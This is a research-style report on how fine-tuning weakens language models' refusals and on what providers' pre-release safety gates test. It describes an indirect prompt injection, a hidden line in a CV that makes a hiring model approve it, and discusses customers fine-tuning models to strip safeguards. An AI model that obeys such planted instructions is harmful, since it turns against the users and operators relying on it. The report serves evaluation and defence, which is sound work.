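# Adversarial testing of fine-tuned language models before release, and the gap in security testing

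## Fine-tuning, adversarial evaluation and who does the testing

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of data to fit it to a task, subject or style. For example, a bank might fine-tune a general chat model on its customer correspondence so that the model answers in the bank's terms. The starting model, meaning the model before this fine-tuning, has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can disrupt that earlier training even when the new data are harmless, so developers have reason to test a fine-tuned model with hostile input before they release it. This is called adversarial evaluation, adversarial testing or red teaming. Who can do this testing, and what they can examine, varies a good deal with how the model reaches its users.

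### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers, developers begin with pre-training, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text during this stage. The resulting base model has wide knowledge, but according to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, it also has some harmful or unwanted tendencies. Developers use a second stage, post-training, to make the model useful and to curb those tendencies.

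Models learn to refuse in this second stage. In the simplest method, described in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), developers pair harmful requests with refusals and train the model to reproduce the refusals. Another common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

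*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse: plain supervised examples, examples that include reasoning about the safety decision, and preferences between answers. Across three models, the training method changed how the network computed a refusal. No method achieved all three of the desired properties, which were avoiding dependence on a few fragile components, preserving general ability and remaining open to small corrections. Xue and colleagues trace the refusal of innocent questions to harmless wording that happened to occur in the harmful training requests.

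Refusal is a learned behavior, stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. Providers often add filters to block harmful input or output, but these are separate from the weights, so a person who downloads only the weights does not get them.

### What fine-tuning does to refusal

Any further training that changes a model's weights can also change what it refuses. Safety drift is a change in measured safety, for better or worse, between the starting model and the fine-tuned one. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using two benign datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to lay out a plan after fine-tuning on a general collection of instructions and answers, but still refused after fine-tuning on school mathematics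 problems.

A fine-tuned model can comply with more harmful requests even though its internal state still distinguishes them from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues tested for this distinction with probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state while it processes a request. They fitted the probes on eight starting models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including the 84 in which compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points. Just before the answer begins, however, the internal states for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones. Probes detect information that a network carries, but the network may not use it, so testers have to look at the model's answers.

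Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on, the adapter. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a large table of weights *W*₀. LoRA adds a second term to the result *h*:

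*h* = *W*₀*x* + *BAx*

Only *A* and *B* change during training. If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where *r* (the rank) is far smaller than *d* or *k*. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, *W*₀ can be 12,288 by 12,288. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of its roughly 151 million entries, whereas an adapter of rank 4 has about 98,000. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the starting model until training begins. The adapted share is now typically below 1% of all parameters, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026).

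A model with an adapter may lose its original refusals even though the original weights stay fixed, because its output depends on the sum of the two terms. Most of the weakened models that Cao and colleagues found had adapters, although full fine-tuning of the same models weakened refusal more. Adapters also increase the number of models to test. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, against 35 terabytes as full copies, and an operator can swap one adapter for another quickly. One starting model can therefore serve a hundred customers, each with a version that behaves differently.

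### Adversarial evaluation and attack success rate

Adversarial evaluation uses inputs or conditions chosen to make the model fail, whereas ordinary evaluation uses test questions that resemble what users will send. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, recommends including both openly hostile queries and ones that look innocent but touch on a sensitive subject. In its workflow, testers start with a written policy on what the model must not produce, find or write inputs for each part of the policy, run them, label the outputs and report the failures. Because testers choose difficult inputs, a 20% failure rate does not mean that one user in five will encounter a failure.

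The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that a scorer counts as making the model fail. The scorer may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that scores another model's answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the rate depends on which harmful requests the testers used, what the attacker could do, what counted as success and how the testers combined repeated attempts. Two published rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing. For example, suppose an attack on a model works one time in ten. Its success rate is 10% if the testers score each attempt separately, but about 65% if they count a success whenever any of ten independent attempts works.

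A release gate is a check that a model must pass before anyone can deploy it. The coverage of a test suite is the set of failures it can detect. Adding questions does not necessarily extend coverage. For example, ten thousand questions about violent crime will not reveal that a model leaks customer records.

### Misuse and security failure

Misuse occurs when a user gets the model to help harm others. The bank robbery request is an example, and testers hope the model will refuse it. Some categories of misuse are high-consequence, meaning that a single successful attempt could do severe harm. These are mainly biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks.

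A security failure harms the model's own user or operator. The model might follow planted instructions, leak data or write insecure code. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes something the model later reads instead of prompting it directly. It works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's text as one stream, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next.

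*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports on a study led from Duke University that found hidden instructions in about 1% of 200,000 real résumés, with a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. The researchers chose not to test whether the instructions worked, and some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained them.

A typical misuse test sends the model harmful requests and counts refusals, so it does not measure resistance to instructions hidden in a document. Refusal training does not cover the sentence in the CV, because approving a candidate is an ordinary thing for a hiring tool to do. The model's mistake is following an instruction that came from the CV. Refusal tests are even less suited to detecting insecure code, because the request is legitimate and the user wants a full answer. Conversely, a model that ignores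 every instruction hidden in a document might still help its user plan a robbery.

In the planted-instruction tests of *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for models that carry out tasks with tools, a judge model counted 19.6% of attack runs as successful on average, while no model refused in more than 1.0% of cases. Most runs therefore ended with neither a successful attack nor a refusal, and a count of refusals would have missed whatever protected the models in those runs.

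Readers of test reports need to check how each report uses "safety" and "security", because usage is far from settled. NIST lists misuse enablement as a separate attacker's goal, alongside breaches of integrity, privacy and availability. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide the field by intent, assigning accidents to safety and deliberate exploitation to security. They note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted malicious use under safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from NVIDIA, puts misuse under security. A model that "passed safety testing" may therefore not have been tested against planted instructions. Dividing failures by who suffers the harm avoids some of this confusion, though one attack can do both kinds of damage, e.g. when a planted instruction makes a model produce material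 that harms third parties.

### Three routes to release

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes how customers fine-tune models on a provider's platform. The customer uploads example prompts with the desired answers, OpenAI updates the weights, and the customer then queries the new model over the internet. The customer knows the data and the intended product but never holds the weights. The provider has the weights and the uploaded data but may know little about the product. Either can test the model, and OpenAI runs its own safety checks and tells customers to run their own evaluations. Members of the public can at most query the finished product.

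OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from its remaining customers after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they are built on. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) also named Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such a service or planned to.

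The second route uses open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A developer fine-tunes such a model and publishes the result. That developer has the weights and the fine-tuning data and can run any test. Anyone who downloads the new model can also test it, including with tests that read its internal states, but can see the fine-tuning data only if the developer publishes them. The company that made the original model need not be involved and may not know the new version exists. NIST warns that malicious behaviour planted in a pre-trained model can survive later fine-tuning by someone else, who may not know it is there.

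Laboratories also fine-tune their own models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers alternating between post-training and tests until a model meets its specification, then updating it after release, often through continual fine-tuning. The laboratory is in the best position to test the model because it has the weights, the data and earlier versions for comparison. While the weights remain private, outside evaluators have only the access the laboratory grants, which may be limited to sending queries. The report finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are safeguarded and evaluated.

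### Four sources of trouble

A fine-tuned model can go wrong through the actions of quite different people, and the party able to catch the problem changes with them.

| Source of trouble | What the person controls | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental drift | Fine-tuning data, with no harmful aim | Whoever fine-tunes the model; on a platform, also the provider |
| A customer who tunes for harm | Fine-tuning data, chosen to weaken safeguards | The platform's provider |
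| An outsider who attacks the deployed model | Queries, or documents and web pages the model reads | The developer or operator; outside testers with access |
| Someone who changes downloaded weights | The weights themselves | The developer, before publishing them |

An honest developer can check for accidental drift by running the same tests on the model before and after fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tunes a model for harm won't want to report the result, so the provider has to test the fine-tuned model. Research on defences, e.g. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), treats harmful fine-tuning as a significant threat to models with safety training. Screening the uploaded data is not enough to stop it, since Stanford HAI found that training examples that content filters did not flag could also break down refusals.

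Outsiders who attack a deployed model took no part in training it. They may be users who try to talk the model out of a refusal, or third parties like the job candidate, who only control something the model reads. A test that sends queries straight to the model covers attacks by users but can entirely miss attacks by third parties, which arrive through the documents, web pages and tools that the finished product uses.

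NIST groups customers who fine-tune a provider's model to cause harm with people who download a model's weights, because both can modify the model's parameters. The two cases differ for testing because a provider can examine a customer's model after training and decline to run it, but nobody can do this with a downloaded copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the spread of risk after weights are released as irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal states in a way that weakens its safeguards, by accident or on purpose. To find out how well an open-weight model resists tampering, a developer has to tamper with a copy before release.

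## Does a fine-tuned model need new tests?

The evidence is against relying on the starting model's published test results for a fine-tuned model, though these are often available and using them would save time and money. Fine-tuning on harmless data often changes how a model responds to harmful requests, and developers cannot reliably predict the size or direction of the change from the starting model's scores or the subject of the new data.

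### The first evidence, from 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested both with 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). After one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, the share of answers scoring 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

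Deliberately harmful training data did more damage, but the researchers still worried about accidental damage because it is easy to overlook. They imagined a company that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for high school students, trusts the model's original safety training and never checks whether it still works.

Both models are long out of date, and two models are too few to show how common the problem is. Later studies covered many more models and subjects.

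### How far newer models drift

In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether a starting model's safety results still hold after fine-tuning. They examined 100 models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use, and others were controlled adaptations of open models, which they assessed alongside the originals. The changes on general and subject-specific safety benchmarks were large and varied, and the same model often improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

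Using deployed models makes this evidence more realistic, but it also makes the causes harder to identify, because a company may have added safety examples to its training data. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by giving every model the same treatment.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, ran such an experiment to demonstrate SafeTune, their software for measuring and repairing drift. They took four open chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and briefly fine-tuned each one with LoRA adapters on up to five kinds of harmless data. They averaged each model's refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and data, the fine-tuned model refused less than its starting model. The table gives the starting averages and the changes in percentage points.

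| Starting model | Average refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

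The code column shows that knowing the type of data does little to help a developer predict how much fine-tuning will change a model's refusal rate. Qwen3-4B hardly changed, while Llama-3.2-3B went from refusing 78.1% of harmful requests to refusing 13.6%. Knowing the starting score helps no more. The two Llama models started about two points apart, but after fine-tuning on the same code data, one fell by 29 points and the other by 65.

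Each figure comes from a single training run, but safety scores can vary between repeated runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined this problem with 150 fine-tuned checkpoints. The small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance, though the falls of 20 points or more are harder to explain that way. All 16 models also had the same light training, and Seth and colleagues warn that the pattern may change with longer training or full fine-tuning.

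Other studies report smaller average increases in attack success. *SafeGene* (2026) found that the average attack success rate across five model families rose from 32.2% to 39.9% after fine-tuning for particular tasks. In *NeST* (2026), the average was 44.5% for the starting models and 53.8% for the ten models fine-tuned from them. The rate for one of the ten, a version of Phi-4-mini fine-tuned for Chinese reasoning and science, rose from 25.7% to 58.0%, so a modest average increase can include a model that has become much worse. Both papers propose repairs for this drift, which gives their authors some reason to choose models that show it.

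Fine-tuning on ordinary business data can make a model much less likely to refuse adversarial prompts. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes training open chat models on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking service's customer support. Before fine-tuning, the models strongly refused 42.6% of adversarial prompts on average. Afterwards the figure was below 10%, and the damage was worst when the researchers left customers' personal data in the messages.

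### Why one benchmark is not enough

One of the medical models in the SafeTune experiment, based on Llama-3.1-8B, refused 79.5% of harmful requests on the HarmBench benchmark but 22.1% on AdvBench.

The two benchmarks differ in their scorers as well as their requests. HarmBench uses a trained classifier to judge each answer, while AdvBench uses a simple program that checks whether the answer opens with a stock refusal phrase. Medical training may change how a model words its refusals, and a reply that declines in unfamiliar words, or is vague and useless, could pass the classifier but fail the phrase check. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scoring, though how much can't be determined from the two rates alone.

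HarmBench is sometimes the harsher of the two benchmarks. Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate fell from 87.0% to 57.5% on HarmBench and from 96.0% to 81.5% on AdvBench. Its score on a medical exam barely moved, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a developer who checked only its medical knowledge would have seen little wrong.

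General benchmarks can also miss failures that matter to a particular business. In another SafeTune case study, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to help assess credit risk. Its refusal rate for general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial prompts about fair lending, however, it stopped refusing altogether, and the share of answers that cited a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

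The fair-lending result is less dramatic than it looks. The starting model refused only 8.3% of those prompts, so it was already a poor choice for the job. The published percentages would also fit a set of only 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none and biased answers rose from 16 to 23. Even so, the example shows why a lender needs its own tests. The general benchmark did not reveal, before or after fine-tuning, that the model justified loan decisions by religion.

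### Drift in other languages

After fine-tuning, a model can still refuse harmful requests in English but stop refusing them in another language. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, studied this with six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into eight other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Irish and Tagalog. They trained each fine-tuned model on the examples in one language. The researchers evaluated 357 models, counting the originals, repeated runs and variations in training. They tested each model on 440 adversarial prompts in English, and tested most models on the same prompts in their training language as well.

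Testing a fine-tuned model only in English can miss an increase in harmful compliance, as it would have with Gemma-3-4B. Training that model on the English examples barely changed how often it complied with harmful English prompts, and training it on other languages generally made it comply with fewer of them. But the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as the starting model. The ratio may be this large partly because models usually complied less in other languages before fine-tuning. Across all the models, in about two-thirds of cases, compliance changed more when a model was trained and tested in another language than when it was trained and tested in English.

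Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful prompts even in a language missing from the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic classifier flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful prompts before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterward. There was no detectable change in English. The Korean figure still rose to about 18% when the researchers trained the model on only English and Chinese.

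Classifiers make mistakes, so the researchers asked three native Korean speakers from outside the team to read answers without knowing which model had produced them. All three found a rise, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier reported. A company that serves customers in Korean could have tested this model thoroughly in English and missed the rise.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

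If researchers understood what causes drift, developers might be able to predict which models need the most testing. There are several competing explanations, some much better supported than others.

The simplest explanation is general damage: the model loses part of its earlier training as it learns something new. Qi and colleagues suggested this in 2023, along with a possible tension between being helpful and being harmless. General damage probably contributes, but it cannot explain the whole effect. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained Tiny Aya to summarise news articles in one sentence. The model improved at the task, but the classifier flagged 4.5 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmful prompts. Its general ability also fell, which indicates some damage. The researchers then tested random changes to the weights, as large as those from their original fine-tuning. The random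 changes produced no detectable rise in flagged Korean answers, while the original fine-tuning produced a rise of 14.1 points, so the effect depends on the direction of the changes and not only on their size.

Another explanation is that some harmless examples conflict with safety. Training adjusts the model's weights using each example's gradient, the direction of change that makes the model fit that example better, and for some harmless examples that direction might also undo refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by training on examples with the most conflict, examples with the least and examples chosen at random. All three sets weakened refusals to a similar degree. Conflict may well cause drift in some cases, but drift also happens when there is little conflict.

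Guo and colleagues propose instead that refusal depends on a few especially sensitive directions in the weights. They measured sensitivity with a version of the Fisher information matrix:

*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *g*ᵢ*g*ᵢᵀ

Here *N* is the number of prompts, and *g*ᵢ measures how the log-probability of the desired answer to prompt *i* changes with a small change in each weight. For a harmful prompt, the desired answer is a refusal. The largest eigenvalue of *F* is the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Before safety training, the top direction in each part of the network accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions, so the sensitivity for refusals was concentrated in fewer directions.

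The researchers then trained models to refuse almost every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate rose from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In one part of the final layer, sensitivity increased 11.2 times for refusals and 1.2 times for science questions. This fits the idea that a small change to the weights can harm refusals much more than general knowledge. It is less clear that safety has its own region of the weights. Seth and colleagues cite an earlier study that could not cleanly separate the changes that affect safety from those that affect ability.

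The best-supported account of the change inside the model is a failure of what Guo and colleagues call routing. The model still represents a request as harmful, but its last layers no longer turn that information into a refusal. When the researchers decoded the fine-tuned model's internal state layer by layer, the signal for refusing still grew, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. A small number of safety examples restored the refusals, which would be surprising if the model had lost the underlying information.

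They also copied internal states between the safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time, to see which layers controlled the outcome. The final layer had the largest effect. This is causal evidence, but it is weaker than it seems because the state after the final layer largely determines the next word in any language model.

The probe results of Cao and colleagues fit this account. In many of the models they trained on Alpaca and on Dolly, another general-purpose dataset, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request was at least as large as before fine-tuning. Just before the answer, only about 27% to 49% of the original separation remained. Two groups using different techniques have thus placed the failure after the model has processed the request.

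Developers cannot yet use these findings to predict which models will drift. Hawkins and colleagues found that small internal shifts made Llama models comply more with harmful prompts and made Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B comply less. The role of the training data is also unsettled. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage, and they argue that drift depends on whether training teaches the model to answer what it would previously have refused. Yet in the SafeTune experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, which Wang and colleagues also used, fell 40 points after training on general instructions. The two teams used different data and scoring, and nobody has worked out which difference explains the conflicting results.

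### Models that stay level or improve

Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. Of the 138 models that Cao and colleagues tested, 54 did not show a rise of ten points or more in compliance with harmful requests. Maths data did little harm to any of the four models in the SafeTune experiment, which fits Cao and colleagues' bank robbery example. A developer who fine-tunes on maths problems has more reason for optimism than one who uses general instructions, but a loss of five or six points could still matter, depending on the requests.

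*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared how safely medical models and their starting models controlled a robot that assists patients. UltraMedical consistently improved on its starting models. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe got worse, and the result for MedGemma depended on the size of the model. Overall, medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit. UltraMedical's improvement shows that a model can gain medical training without losing safety, at least on this test.

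Some apparent safety improvements may be signs of a broken model. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in Hawkins and colleagues' study, complied with fewer harmful prompts after fine-tuning in every language except Chinese. It also complied with fewer harmless ones, and the researchers suspect that its general quality had collapsed. A model that answers nothing properly will do well on a test that only counts harmful answers, so a developer should also test it with harmless requests.

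These cases weaken any claim that fine-tuning always damages safety. But they give developers little reason to skip testing, because developers can only find out whether a particular model is still as safe as it was before fine-tuning by testing it.

### What a developer can reuse

A developer cannot assume that a model that refused 80% of harmful requests before fine-tuning will refuse a similar share afterwards. A good test result for one customer's adapter is also weak evidence about another customer's adapter for the same model, especially when their training data differ in subject or language.

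The old results are still useful as a baseline if the developer can repeat the tests under the same conditions. A published score may come from a different scorer or different instructions to the model, and the HarmBench and AdvBench figures show how misleading it could be to compare that score with the developer's own.

Failures found in the starting model are a more reliable guide to the fine-tuned model than passes are. If the starting model gave biased answers about loans, fine-tuning on ordinary loan data is unlikely to fix them, and the developer knows to test for that bias first. Tests of what the starting model knows are also partly reusable, because a model that could explain something dangerous before fine-tuning can probably still do so. Seth and colleagues caution that a lower refusal rate is not evidence that a model has gained hazardous knowledge. But an earlier finding that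 a model lacked a dangerous skill may no longer hold after training in that subject, e.g. on cyber security data.

Separate safety filters need some attention even when the developer does not change them. An unchanged filter should treat the same text the same way, but the fine-tuned model will produce different text. In Nikkumbh and colleagues' study, the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that the classifier flagged rose by 5.5 percentage points after the model was fine-tuned, so the same filter in a product might block more legitimate answers. If the developer fine-tunes the filter too, its earlier test results are no more reliable than the model's. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues tested three purpose-built safety classifiers and showed that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can remove a classifier's safety training entirely.

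Most of this evidence concerns misuse. The SafeTune experiment did not test planted instructions or attacks spread over several conversation turns, and the other studies mainly measured how models respond to harmful requests. The evidence therefore does not show how much fine-tuning changes a model's resistance to security failures.

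## The checks fine-tuning platforms run and the security categories they omit

A company that fine-tunes a model on a provider's platform may get some adversarial testing without asking for it. OpenAI and Microsoft have each described checks that run automatically after training and block the release of models that fail. Both companies test mainly for harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm. Neither company's published list includes planted instructions or insecure code, so a model can pass and still be easy for an attacker to use against its users.

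### OpenAI's gate

OpenAI checks the training file before training. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on the company's forum, a customer quoted the error message for a rejected file. According to the message, OpenAI's moderation system blocks a file if too many of its examples violate the usage policies, or if the file is meant to produce outputs that would.

Once training finishes, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories. Four of them cover hate, threatening hate, threatening harassment and violence. Two cover sexual content, one of them specifically involving minors, and two cover self-harm. The other five are illicit acts, propaganda, advice, sensitive data and highly sensitive data. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many of the model's answers fail in any one category. The customer learns which categories the model failed and can add training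 examples to address them and try again.

OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test prompts, and some of its category descriptions are vague. "Advice", for example, covers advice that violates OpenAI's policies. "Illicit" is clearer. It covers instructions for illegal acts, and the guide's example is shoplifting, so it might also catch requests for help breaking into a computer network or making a chemical weapon. But a single threshold for the whole category could hide a rare and serious failure. If most of the test prompts concern petty crime, a model could pass despite answering one about a nerve agent.

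OpenAI has other protections against high-consequence misuse that act while a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers, introduced with GPT-5, that rate requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and, if the requests continue, cuts off its access to GPT-5, usually after seven days. OpenAI may also block individual users for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. As described, however, the classifiers would not cover the models that OpenAI's guide lists for supervised fine-tuning, which are all versions of the older GPT-4.1.

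### Microsoft's gate

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft scans the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. After training, an automated system holds a simulated conversation with the new model and measures how often the model produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer cannot deploy the model.

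Customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have changed the content filters on their account. They pay nothing for a training run that ends in a rejected model. Microsoft runs the evaluation in a private workspace and keeps only the final result, which is whether the model can be deployed. This protects the customer's data but leaves little evidence of how close a model came to failing.

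The description is fairly old, since it lists GPT-4o and GPT-4 among the most advanced models available for fine-tuning, and Microsoft may have added categories since then. Under Microsoft's general fine-tuning instructions, a customer who pauses a job gets a deployable checkpoint only after safety evaluations are complete.

### What Amazon and Google publish

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs automated tests on fine-tuned models to check for responses that are inconsistent with the licence terms and policies of the outside company that made the starting model, according to its document *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Amazon may bill the customer for a job that fails. If a job conflicts with Anthropic's terms, the error message tells the customer to contact support, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*. Neither document lists the categories or thresholds, so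 a customer can't tell in advance what the tests cover.

Amazon leaves some of the checking to its customers. AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization* recommends setting up alerts for jailbreak prompts and sensitive information in training files. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that approved businesses can adjust the moderation of two of Amazon's own models in four areas, including security. They cannot change the controls that protect children and privacy. Two customers may therefore run the same model with different protections, and a test of one customer's version would be weak evidence about the other's.

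Google's tuning instructions do not mention a safety test that a tuned model must pass. Google Cloud's guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes an optional evaluation that can run automatically after training. The customer chooses what to measure, and the guide's example measures fluency. Google Cloud charges for these evaluations as it would for a batch of ordinary queries. Gemini models also have separate filters, which block harmful output without directly changing how the model behaves, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

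Google may well run safety tests that it does not describe, and the other three companies may test for more than their published categories show, but customers can't plan around tests that no one has described.

### Which risks each list names

The table below compares the two published gates with Microsoft's optional tests, two public safety benchmarks and a recent guide for businesses. The first ten rows are the main security risks in software built on language models, taken from the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The last three rows are the high-consequence categories of misuse. Amazon and Google have no columns because their documents don't list test categories.

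Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues built the first benchmark, *HELM Safety*, from five existing test sets and ran it on 24 models. It covers violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. The second is version 1.0 of AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons. It covers 12 hazards, including indiscriminate weapons, non-violent crime, privacy and specialised advice.

NVIDIA and Microsoft published the guide, a white paper on open-weight models, in October 2026. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes it as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) reports tests in four of the guide's risk areas: adversarial misuse, profiling of people, excessive output and overreliance on the model. According to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden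 falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026), the guide also urges organisations to verify a model's origin before they test it.

"Yes" means a list names the risk. "Partly" means the list covers only some of the risk, or a broader category would probably catch some cases. The marks in the last column are based only on the four risk areas and the advice about origin, so the rest of the taxonomy may or may not cover a risk marked with a dash.

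| Risk | OpenAI gate | Microsoft gate | Microsoft optional evaluators | HELM Safety | AILuminate 1.0 | NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | – |
| Supply chain (compromised models, data or software from others) | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
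| Poisoning of data or models | No | No | No | No | No | – |
| Improper output handling (other software trusts the model's output) | No | No | Partly | No | No | – |
| Excessive agency (the model can do more than it needs to) | No | No | Partly | No | No | – |
| Leak of the operator's hidden instructions | No | No | No | No | No | – |
| Weaknesses in the database a model searches | No | No | No | No | No | – |
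| Misinformation | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Biological misuse | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Chemical misuse | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cyber misuse | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

OpenAI's list partly covers two of the ten OWASP risks, and Microsoft's gate covers none. Even OpenAI's two marks are generous. Its "sensitive" categories concern data that violate its policies, which may or may not include a customer's private records. Its "advice" category might catch bad medical advice, which is only one kind of misinformation. The first row includes only planted instructions, although OWASP also includes users' own attempts to override a model's rules. HELM Safety tests some of those attempts through HarmBench, one of its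 five test sets, which measures how well jailbreaks work.

A platform cannot test the database that a product searches, or the software that handles the model's answers, because it doesn't have them. Leaving out tests for planted instructions and poisoning is harder to excuse, because both depend partly on the model itself, and the platform has the model and its training data.

The lists cover high-consequence misuse better, though mostly incidentally. Microsoft's gate has no category for weapons, but its definition of violence includes descriptions of them. HELM Safety's six category names mention neither weapons nor hacking, but HarmBench has requests about both. AILuminate is the only list in the table with a category specifically for high-consequence weapons. A broad category can show that a model has become more willing to help with crime in general, but it's a poor way to find out whether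 the model would help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

### Why the lists leave out security

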